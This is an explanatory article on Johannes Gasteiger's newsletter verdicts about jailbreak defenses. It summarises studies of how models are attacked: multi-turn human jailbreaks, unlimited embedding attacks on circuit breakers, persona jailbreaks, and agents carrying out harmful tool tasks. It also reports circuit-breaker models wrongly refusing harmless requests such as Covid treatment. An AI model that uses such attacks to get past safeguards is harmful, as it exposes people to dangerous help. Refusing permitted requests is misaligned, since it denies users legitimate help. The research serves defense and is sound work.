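# Johannes Gasteiger's newsletter commentary on jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and unlearning

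## The newsletter, its author and how he judges a defense

*AI Safety at the Frontier* is a monthly newsletter in which Johannes Gasteiger, an alignment science researcher at the AI company Anthropic, summarizes and comments on the AI safety papers he considers best. It regularly covers attempts to make language models misbehave. Developers train models such as Anthropic's Claude to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon, and often add filters around the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what these safeguards should block. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain, because whoever finds one can share it with people who lack the skill to find their own.

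Some defenses train the model to refuse more reliably. Others are filters that monitor the conversation from outside. A filter can read the text or the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. Any defense that reads or changes activations is a representation-based safeguard. The simplest example is an activation probe, a small classifier that uses activations to estimate, for example, whether the content is harmful.

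Filters do little to protect an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Whoever downloads the model can switch the filters off, and can often remove its refusals too by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the dangerous knowledge itself out of such models. Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Pretraining data filtering leaves the material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

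Gasteiger made such selections privately for about a year before publishing the July 2024 issue, and he then added the earlier months back to September 2023. He covered papers, mostly in machine learning, and left out posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI safety, because the newsletter was for forum readers who might miss research published elsewhere. By *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights February 25* he was calling the selection "primarily concerned with papers" and had added frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, to its scope. He could easily have left out a defense that its developer described only in a blog post, so his silence about a defense doesn't imply a judgment on it.

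The tagline ends with "Obviously, subjective." Each issue names a paper of the month, occasionally two, and groups the other highlights by theme. The first public choice was *Safetywashing*, in which researchers from the Center for AI Safety, Berkeley, Stanford and Keio University checked which safety benchmark scores rise as models become more capable. Many did, including those on older tests with adversarially written text. But for the models they measured, resistance to jailbreaks and to optimized attacks on images had either no correlation with capability or a negative one. If that pattern holds, ordinary progress will not fix jailbreaks, and somebody has to work on them directly. Gasteiger loved the approach as a sanity check, but did not consider it a full substitute for theoretical arguments or other experiments.

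Most of each issue is summary, and finding Gasteiger's opinions takes some care. In 2024 he often marked them with "I". After summarizing a paper on image-based jailbreaks, which worked on the attacked models but rarely carried over to others, he wrote that the result made him "a bit more optimistic" about models that outsiders can reach only through a developer's interface. Later issues hardly use the first person. In those, his assessment usually comes in the last paragraph on a paper, often next to limits that the paper's authors admit, and readers can distinguish the two only by a phrase like "the authors acknowledge".

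The newsletter directory Reletter lists 29 issues of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, one for each month from September 2023 to January 2026. The January issue appears to be the last so far, since it was already four months old when Reletter recorded it. Gasteiger's views on anything after that month are unknown.

### Gasteiger and Anthropic

Gasteiger took his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich, in Stephan Günnemann's group for data analytics and machine learning. He published his earlier papers as Johannes Klicpera. His focus there was machine learning for graphs and molecules, according to the university's page *Johannes Gasteiger, né Klicpera*, though a biography from his time as a doctoral student, printed with *Distilling large GNNs for molecules*, also lists robustness among his interests, alongside scalability, accuracy, fairness and applications. The biography also mentions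 internships at DeepMind and at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

He went from Munich to Google Research in Zürich. His papers show that he moved to Anthropic between February 2024 and February 2025. One from the start of that period gives a Google email address for him, and one from the end lists Google Research with the note "Now at Anthropic". The newsletter went public in the same period, so it is unclear whether he was an Anthropic employee when he wrote the mid-2024 verdicts. The Anthropic work he announced in March 2025 concerned AI systems that quietly sabotage research, a different problem from jailbreaks.

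Gasteiger labels his opinions on Bluesky as his own, but he has a conflict of interest because he works at Anthropic and praises several of its defenses. In *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, he named two papers of the month, both on activation probes. One was from Anthropic and the other from Google DeepMind, where he was once an intern. Anthropic researchers contributed to five of the seven papers he featured that month.

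His verdicts may still be right. Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research, and one of those five papers describes an attack that partly gets around Anthropic's classifiers, which Gasteiger reported without softening it. But this kind of bias could affect which papers he chooses as easily as his tone, and a reader who sees only the chosen papers can't check for that. His criticism of an Anthropic defense therefore deserves somewhat more weight than his praise of one, unless the praise is based on tests by outsiders.

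### Adversarial robustness and the Munich group

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. An ordinary test measures how often a model gets typical inputs right, but robustness depends on the worst input an attacker can find. A model can therefore do well on ordinary tests and still have poor robustness. Around 2014, researchers found that they could fool accurate image classifiers with surprisingly little effort by computing which changes to a picture would push the classifier toward a wrong answer.

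Günnemann's group studied the same weakness in graph neural networks, which learn from data made of nodes and links, such as a social network. For example, a graph neural network might detect fake news partly from who is connected to whom, which gives people who spread fake news a reason to add or remove a few connections until the detector passes them. A successful attack sets an upper limit on how robust the detector is, and a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed sets a lower limit.

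Such a proof is called a robustness certificate, and Gasteiger, still as Klicpera, co-authored one. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, built on a technique called randomized smoothing. Start with any classifier f and an input x. Make many randomly altered copies φ(x), let f classify each of them, and output the majority vote:

g(x) = arg max_y Pr( f(φ(x)) = y )

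Let p be the winner's share of the votes on the input x, and let x̃ be any input the attacker could reach within a fixed budget, such as a maximum number of added links and a maximum number of deleted links. The method computes the smallest share the winner could get on x̃ from any classifier that gives it the share p on x. If that smallest share stays above one half for every x̃ within the budget, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. Because p is estimated by sampling, with a million altered copies per input in the graph experiments, the guarantee is statistical and holds with 99% confidence.

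Graphs are difficult because most of their possible links are absent. In one standard test graph with 2,810 nodes, flipping every possible link with a probability of just 1% would add about 79,000 random links, or 28 per node, where the average node has six. The vote would then reflect noise. Bojchevski and his co-authors therefore flipped existing and absent entries at different rates. This raised the average number of changes to a node's attributes that they could certify from about two to about ten deletions or a little over three additions. They still concluded that none of the graph networks they tested was really robust, especially against changes to the links. They also sharply distinguished certificates from all other defenses, for which one should never assume that future attackers will fail.

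Later work from the group supported that warning. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defenses into categories and picked seven for a closer test, usually the most cited in its category. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they could not pick easy targets. Nearly all the original papers had relied on attacks that did not take the defense into account. Mujkanovic and his colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense being tested. None of the seven defenses, one of which came from Günnemann's own group, was as robust as originally reported. Most were little or no better than an undefended network, and some were worse.

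This is because many of the defenses had started from one known attack, found something that distinguished its changes from normal data, and filtered that out. An attacker who knows about the filter avoids it. Mujkanovic and colleagues called this a "bitter lesson" that computer vision researchers had already learned, when Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting attacks and Athalye and colleagues then broke seven of nine further defenses. Gasteiger did not co-write this paper, but he has written others with three of its four authors.

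He is an author of two papers that brought the group's approach to language models. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) argued in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that developers can test their models on a large scale if an automated attack needs much less computing. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) showed in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that an attack that does not adapt to the model can make it look far more robust than it is.

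Certificates have been harder to apply to language models. They need a budget, which is a limit on how far the attacker may change the input, but someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can type anything. The evidence for a language model's defenses therefore comes mostly from attacks, and it is only as good as those attacks. Software generates some of them, and others come from red teaming, which means hiring or inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

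The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior. Because there can be thousands of answers to grade, researchers often use another language model to judge which attempts succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that such judges do not measure adversarial robustness reliably. A low attack success rate can therefore mean a strong defense, a weak attack or a poor judge.

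### What he asks of a defense

The closest Gasteiger has come to publishing a checklist for judging defenses is a remark from August 2024 about a method meant to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of open-weight models. After discussing the method's weaknesses, he listed the usual problems in robustness work: "Novel attacks, new scenarios, and false positives."

A novel attack is one the designers had not seen when they built the defense. Mujkanovic and his colleagues encountered this problem with graph networks, and an adaptive attack is the strictest test for it. New scenarios are a separate problem because they don't require a clever attacker. For example, designers might train and test a defense on one kind of harmful request in short English conversations, while users bring another kind in long conversations or other languages. A defense can withstand every attack its designers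 thought of and still fail on such inputs.

False positives are harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. They matter because nearly all requests are harmless. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day and blocks 1% of them, it turns away 10,000, and few companies would keep such a filter for long. A defense can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything, so that rate means little without knowing how many harmless requests the defense blocks. For a method that changes the model itself, the equivalent problem is damage to abilities the model should keep.

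In July 2024, Gasteiger commented on AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich. It tests models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail while an attacker plants malicious instructions in the data they read. He wanted its makers to let people compete with new attacks as well as with new models and defenses. A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated, and designers can tune a defense to it. That month he also noted that the developers of a new training method, which had done well against jailbreaks and in unlearning, had not yet compared it with the most recent alternatives. He also distinguishes between attackers with different capabilities. In August 2024 he called defense against ordinary jailbreaks "a piece of cake" next to defense against fine-tuning, but added that the easier problem was far from solved.

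In November 2024 he wrote that fixed defenses against jailbreaks had repeatedly failed, often within hours of their release. He compared this to computer vision, where a decade of research on adversarial robustness had brought only limited progress. On that record, a new defense tested only by its designers is likely to fail. These remarks open his discussion of an Anthropic paper that proposed responding quickly to new jailbreaks instead of trying to block them all in advance. He tends to use such openings to explain a paper's motivation, so part of the comparison may come from the paper.

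The Munich group may have shaped Gasteiger's standard, though he does not say so. The 2020 certificate paper already warned against trusting defenses that nobody has proved, the re-testing of graph defenses drew the same parallel with computer vision, and Gasteiger was writing with members of the group about attacks only months before the newsletter went public. But by 2024 the failures in computer vision were also common knowledge among people who work on robustness, and he could have learned the lesson from any of them.

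## Training the model itself to resist jailbreaks

Developers can't just wait for more capable models to resist jailbreaks, if Gasteiger's paper of the month for July 2024 is right. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. To do this, they rescaled every benchmark to the same mean and spread, and then computed the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component:

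capability of model i = Σ_j w_j · B_ij

Here B_ij is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight of that benchmark. This one number captures about 71% of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated how well the capability ranking agrees with each safety ranking. The resulting rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

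On ANLI, an older test with sentences that people wrote to fool language models, the correlation with capability was 0.82. For resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, it was between −0.28 and −0.43, so the more capable models were, if anything, easier to jailbreak. But with only 26 models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation within about 0.39 of zero, which includes two of the three. Weak models may also give answers too poor to count as harmful, which would make them look safer than they are. Still, the data rule out a strong benefit from capability.

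In the July issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2024), Gasteiger recommended the test especially to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, where he thought research could easily drift into presenting capability gains as safety. But he also said it requires a proper benchmark, models that can show the failure in question, and fairly smooth progress in capability. The benchmark is the weak point for jailbreaks, because Ren and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks that others had developed on different models. A model could therefore score well just because nobody had aimed an attack at it. Gasteiger's example of a problem that the results make more urgent was power-seeking, not jailbreaks.

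### What attackers achieved in 2024

Skilled people were much better at jailbreaking than the software researchers had used to test defenses. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four published defenses, all built on or around Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Experienced red teamers attacked them using only a chat window. Up to three red teamers worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the answers.

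The human attackers succeeded more than half the time against every defense. Against two of the defenses, six automated attacks combined had succeeded on at most 10% of requests. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, while the automated attacks had only one, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly. The human rate is still more relevant to a chatbot, because its users can send more than one message. It is less informative about a complete product, because the test left out any filters around the model.

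Gasteiger covered this result in the August 2024 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*. In the same issue, he described an automated attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time on several models whose parameters the attacker could read. The attack also produced a universal jailbreak that worked on more than 10% of attempts against GPT models, which outsiders can access only through OpenAI's interface.

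Two months later, in the October 2024 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, he turned to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. He featured AgentHarm, a benchmark from the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute with 110 harmful tasks that each require several tool calls. Many models complied without any jailbreak, and simple universal jailbreaks from the chat setting also worked on agents. A jailbreak does less damage if it also confuses the model, but the jailbroken agents stayed competent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did about as well on the harmful tasks as on comparable harmless ones.

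Gasteiger concluded from AgentHarm and a related benchmark that safeguards developed for chat may not carry over to agents. He suggested that agents need their own approaches and datasets. His caution is justified, because a model that complies with a harmful task when it has tools might also have complied in a chat. Only a comparison of the same requests with and without tools can show whether the tools made the difference. The related benchmark provides a little evidence that they do, since an older Llama model did worse on malicious scenarios that involved tools.

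The one encouraging result came from the image jailbreak paper by Stanford, Anthropic and others that had made Gasteiger a little more optimistic. Researchers who could read a model's parameters found it easy to compute images that jailbroke it on many different requests. But these images worked on other models only if they were closely related, such as two versions from the same training run or models that shared some image training data. Attacking several models at once made the images transfer better only if the models were numerous and similar to the target.

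This was a surprise because text attacks had often worked across models. An attacker who can't read a model's parameters can't compute such an image for it, and would have to use one made for another model. This is much easier if a company has built its commercial model on a public one, because the attacker can develop the image on the public model.

### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary safety training shows a model harmful requests and rewards it for refusing. Adversarial training adds attacks to the examples so that the model also learns to refuse under attack. But the number of possible texts is enormous, and a model trained on one kind of attack often remains vulnerable to others. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations directly instead of searching for texts, on the assumption that one change can stand in for many different inputs. Gasteiger included the method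 in *Paper Highlights, May '24* (2024).

Split the model at one of its layers. Let f compute the activations up to that layer, and let g turn them into an answer. For a request x and a desired answer y, such as a refusal, the training solves

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( g_θ( f_θ(x) + δ ), y ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, and the loss L is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The inner part finds the change δ to the activations that does the most damage, within a size limit ε. The outer part then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the desired answer anyway. Training alternates between the two.

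The inner step can waste effort, because the most damaging change may just make the model talk nonsense, which no attacker wants. The targeted version that Gasteiger covered in July 2024 therefore looks for the change that makes a specific harmful answer most likely:

δ* = arg min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( g_θ( f_θ(x) + δ ), y_harmful )

The model then learns to refuse despite δ*. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* reports that this method beat R2D2, an earlier model trained on attack texts, with a small fraction of the compute. The 2025 journal version also argues for working on activations because ordinary fine-tuning seems to suppress harmful abilities rather than remove them, which means an attacker only has to undo the suppression.

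The limit ε resembles the perturbation limit in a robustness certificate but guarantees much less, because training finds only some of the damaging changes within ε, and a cleverly written text might move the activations further than that.

Gasteiger thought the targeted version worked slightly better against jailbreaks than the original and required no more resources. He also noted that it removed backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behavior, much better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

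Gasteiger had found a comparison with a more recent method missing. A month later, Li and colleagues provided one by testing latent adversarial training and a rival method called circuit breakers on the same base model and the same requests. Together, six automated attacks succeeded on 10% of requests with latent adversarial training and 8.3% with circuit breakers, a difference of four requests out of 240. Human red teamers succeeded on 75.4% and 51.7%, respectively, so a comparison using only automated attacks would have met Gasteiger's complaint but missed most of the difference between the methods.

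### Circuit breakers

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to refuse under pressure, while circuit breakers are meant to work after refusal has failed. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an attacker can word a request in countless ways, but the model must pass through similar activations whenever it writes a harmful answer. Training that disrupts those activations should therefore work regardless of the attack used.

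The method needs two sets of texts. One contains harmful answers, mostly without the requests that led to them, because a model that sees the request would refuse and never enter the harmful state. The other contains harmless conversations and, for models that already refuse well, examples of proper refusals. Let h(x) be the activations of the original model on a text x, and h′(x) those of the model in training. The training minimizes

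L = c_s · max(0, cos(h(x_s), h′(x_s))) + c_r · ‖h(x_r) − h′(x_r)‖

where x_s is a harmful text and x_r a harmless one. The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and it stops at a right angle because the maximum cuts off negative values. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. At the start, all the weight is on the first term. By the end the two have equal weight. When the finished model starts on a harmful answer, its activations no longer support the continuation, and the answer breaks off or becomes incoherent.

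Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against nine attacks that weren't used in training, and also without any attack. Averaged over these ten settings, the rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model, while scores on standard benchmarks dropped by less than 1%. Their stronger model Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with other methods, averaged 0.8%.

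The Munich researchers Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler doubted one of these results. Zou and colleagues had included an attack that, instead of writing text, directly sets the numbers into which a model converts its input, with no limit on their size. It had succeeded on only 15.7% of requests for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama. In computer vision, attacks with no limit should always succeed, so a low rate usually means that the attack is weak. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler slightly improved the attack and reached 100% on both models when they generated 20 answers per request. Without repeated answers, their rates were 57.2% and 51.7%, still several times the original figures.

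This damages the original measurement, but the method less so. Only someone who has downloaded the model can set those numbers, and they could also fine-tune the refusals away. Zou and colleagues had already called the attack "an unrealistically strong threat model" in their paper. Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for a company's private model and recommend it mainly as a sanity check. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn also has an interest in the matter, since he co-developed a competing defense, which Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues presented in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

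The defenders' point does not apply to attacks that use ordinary text. In their 2025 paper on REINFORCE attacks, Geisler, Gasteiger and their co-authors raised the success rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 50%. Their attack produces text, although computing that text requires access to the model's parameters. Li and colleagues' red teamers had no such access and still succeeded on 51.7% of requests. Their successful attempts took about 14 minutes on average. Against Cygnet they succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although Zou and colleagues had measured a 0% success rate for every text attack on it.

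Either the harmful activations vary more than Zou and colleagues assumed, or their training texts covered too few of them. When they trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted best in the category it was trained on, which suggests the second explanation. They had also limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so the human attacks did not contradict their results.

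The Center for AI Safety (2024), where several of the developers work, reports that it took twenty thousand attempts to jailbreak a model with circuit breakers in a competition with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. This figure is more favorable than 14 minutes, but the two are hard to compare because the number of attempts depends on how many came from skilled people and on what the organizers counted as a jailbreak. Circuit breakers probably stop casual attackers and slow down skilled ones.

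Circuit breakers also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 3's refusal rate on real chatbot conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the rate rose from 4% to 38.5%, while Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the same requests. The model with circuit breakers refused to help somebody with Covid get treatment when the request included a promise to stay within the law. It seems to have become more sensitive to suspicious words, which by itself would lower the attack success rate.

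The rise of four percentage points on real conversations matters more to a company. Circuit breakers thus had trouble with all three problems that Gasteiger listed in August 2024 for a different method.

### Is there a direction for refusal?

Researchers have also tried to control models without retraining them, by adding a steering vector to a model's activations while it runs. They compute the vector by subtracting the model's activations on one set of statements from those on a contrasting set. Adding such a vector can make the model talk more about weddings, for example. If refusal also had a direction in activation space, a developer could strengthen it and an attacker could remove it.

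Gasteiger was wary of steering vectors. In July 2024 he covered an analysis by researchers from University College London and the research organization FAR AI, who found that a vector's effect varies greatly between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Some vectors also stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. He called this unreliability "quite worrying" and wanted much more research into when the vectors work before anyone relied on them.

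He then worked on the question himself. Earlier research had suggested that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper from the Technical University of Munich and Google Research that lists him as an author, disputes this. He and his co-authors searched for directions by optimization instead of subtraction, and found whole cones of them. A cone consists of all the combinations

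r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_k b_k, with every λ ≥ 0

of k basic directions b, and every direction in it controls refusal. Larger models had cones with more dimensions, up to five to seven. The researchers also found several directions that work independently, so that interfering with one leaves the effect of another intact.

This makes it risky to build a safeguard around a single direction, because an attack can work through another one. Latent adversarial training may work better, since it allows changes in any direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, models trained this way seemed to spread refusal over more of their activations than models with ordinary safety training. But the 75.4% success rate of the human red teamers suggests that spreading refusal out is not enough. In the February 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Gasteiger also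 pointed out that his own paper does not explain what the different directions do, for example whether each handles a different kind of harmful request.

### Activation capping

In January 2026, Gasteiger covered another method that uses a single direction, but for a different purpose. Researchers from Anthropic and the MATS research program had three open-weight models play 275 kinds of character and recorded the activations. The characters differed most along one direction, which the researchers named the Assistant Axis, with the usual helpful assistant at one end. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near that end. Therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious moved them away from it, and models that had moved further gave more harmful answers.

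Some jailbreaks use this on purpose by getting the model to play another character. Activation capping limits how far the model can move. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points toward the assistant, h the current activations and τ a threshold from normal conversations. At each step the method replaces h with

h + max(0, τ − h·v) · v

If the model is close enough to the assistant, the second term is zero and the activations don't change. If it has moved too far, capping pushes it back to the threshold without changing the activations in any other direction. Capping is therefore gentler than an ordinary steering vector, which changes the activations all the time.

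Capping reduced the success of persona-based jailbreaks by about 60%, without lowering scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding. Gasteiger called it promising, but noted that the tests covered only open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and that the side effects on a model's character remain unclear. About two in five of the successful attacks also still work, and he mentions no attacks designed to evade the cap in his summary. His earlier worry about steering vectors seems relevant, although he did not raise it here.

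The tests of latent adversarial training and circuit breakers used even smaller models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their success rates can't be applied to the leading models of 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also screen conversations with activation probes rather than relying on training alone.

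## Screening conversations with classifiers and activation probes

Between November 2024 and January 2026, Gasteiger's verdicts on filters that screen conversations became steadily more favorable. Filters have a practical advantage over the training methods because a developer can quickly retrain or replace a filter without changing the model.

### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) builds a defense on this advantage. The system monitors for new jailbreaks. When it finds one, a language model writes many variants of it for other harmful requests, 1,000 per attack strategy in the main experiment. The developer then uses these variants and ordinary harmless requests to train a guard, a separate model that decides whether to block each incoming request.

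The researchers tested this with six known attack strategies on three target models, including GPT-4o. After the guard had seen one successful example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For unseen, modified versions of the strategies, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The researchers set the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate for harmless requests about the same, so the gain did not come from blocking requests more indiscriminately. A rival method that looked for telltale text patterns also did well on attacks of the same kind, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the modified ones.

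Gasteiger found the results impressive and the method promising as an additional layer, but "likely insufficient for preventing worst-case scenarios." It works only if the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, because an unnoticed attack doesn't trigger retraining. Peng and colleagues state this assumption themselves. Gasteiger also pointed out that the tested attacks were fairly simple and a single successful attack can cause a catastrophe before the system adapts.

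Some arithmetic shows why the single success matters so much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 15% of the time. The attacker then has a better than even chance of succeeding within five attempts. If the success rate falls 15-fold to 1%, an even chance takes 69 attempts. If it falls 240-fold to about 0.06%, an even chance takes about 1,100 attempts, which is enough to discourage most people but may not deter someone who automates them. These figures assume that attempts are independent, and real ones are not. Attackers learn from their failures, and a developer who notices hundreds of blocked requests can close the account.

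### Constitutional Classifiers

Gasteiger's paper of the month for January 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes how the company builds filters without having to wait for the first attack. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about which kinds of content the filters should allow and which they should block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic varies these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and then trains two classifiers on the result.

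The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, updating its estimate after every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Gasteiger highlighted that the classifiers became considerably more robust when the rules also specified harmless topics. Anthropic can respond quickly to a new kind of attack by changing the rules and generating new training data.

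Anthropic first tested prototype classifiers by having 183 people spend more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one jailbreak that worked for all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation, so Anthropic built an improved version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. Claude blocked 14% of them on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. Adding the improved classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

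Gasteiger's summary gives these figures side by side without mentioning that they belong to two versions of the filter. The 3,000 hours are evidence about the version that was too strict to use.

In a public challenge in February 2025, participants tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Gasteiger's issue came out before the final results, so he could report only that at least one person had passed all eight levels, without a universal jailbreak. The system held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had passed every level. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline universal one, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in total.

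The conditions favored the attackers. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could retrain them after the first successful attack.

Gasteiger had concluded that defense against universal jailbreaks "appears tractable" even with fairly simple classifiers, as one part of a broader strategy. The final result is compatible with this if "tractable" means making universal jailbreaks rare and laborious, but not if it means preventing them completely.

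### The exchange classifier and the linear probe

A year later, Gasteiger chose the successor to these classifiers as one of his two papers of the month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of the older design, which could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. It replaces the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then monitors the answer in the context of that request.

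The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, or rates of 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand attempts. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

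Much of the paper is about reducing the compute that screening requires. Its main idea is a two-stage cascade. A filter that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. The first filter never refuses anything by itself, so it can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

In the final system, the cheap filter is a linear probe, the simplest kind of activation probe. For each token t, it takes the activations a_t from all of the model's layers and computes a score

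z_t = w · a_t + b

where training determines the weights w and the constant b. A high score indicates harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues work out for an open-weight model, it needs about 20,000 times less computation than a small separate classifier.

A single odd word can push the score up, so the training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

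z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Another difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins innocently. A probe that had to predict "harmful" from the first word would learn to distrust innocent openings. The researchers therefore weighted the loss:

L = Σ_t ω_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), with ω_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

Here y is the label of the exchange and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. A token with an average score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, giving the innocent opening a low score therefore barely increases the loss, as long as the harmful part gets a high one. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the loss. This is appropriate because a single alarm can cut off an answer when the probe is in use. According to Gasteiger's summary, leaving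 out either the smoothing or the weighting roughly tripled the attack success rate.

The finished system sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. The system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. In 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

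One vulnerability is too few to prove that the new system is more robust. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the older design, a result this good would still happen about 15% of the time. According to a footnote, participants in the same kind of bounty program found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version without the probe, but experts outside the program later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

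The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. That is 500 wrong refusals per million harmless requests instead of 3,800. Gasteiger repeated this comparison, but it overstates the improvement. The 0.38% represents about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design on real traffic, it refused only 0.073%. The exchange classifier without a probe refused 0.038%, less than the final system. The evidence for the saving in computation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the drop in refusals.

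### Google DeepMind's probes for long texts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because defenders ask very similar questions. Their probes trained on short requests failed when the harmful part was somewhere in a very long text, such as a large codebase.

The reason is that a simple probe averages its scores over all n tokens:

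score = (1/n) · Σ_j w · x_j

where x_j stands for the activations at token j. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and harmless tokens score −1. Among 100 harmless tokens, the average is +2 and the probe raises the alarm. Among 900,000 harmless tokens, the average is −0.999 and the request passes. In the tests, plain averaging missed 99% of attacks in long texts. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

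The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps only the highest:

score = max_t ( Σ_j α_j v_j / Σ_j α_j ), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its learned weight. Harmless text elsewhere can't lower the maximum. This cut misses to 3%, even though the probe was trained only on short texts. Training an attention probe on long texts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

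Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely, because each additional window is another chance for one. On long harmless texts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the false alarm rate rose from 0% with the attention probe to 1.23% with the maximum. A variant that took maxima over single tokens wrongly flagged 82% of these texts. Gasteiger reported the fall in misses but not the rise in false alarms. Few requests are this long, so the effect on ordinary users is probably small, but programmers who work with large codebases could notice it.

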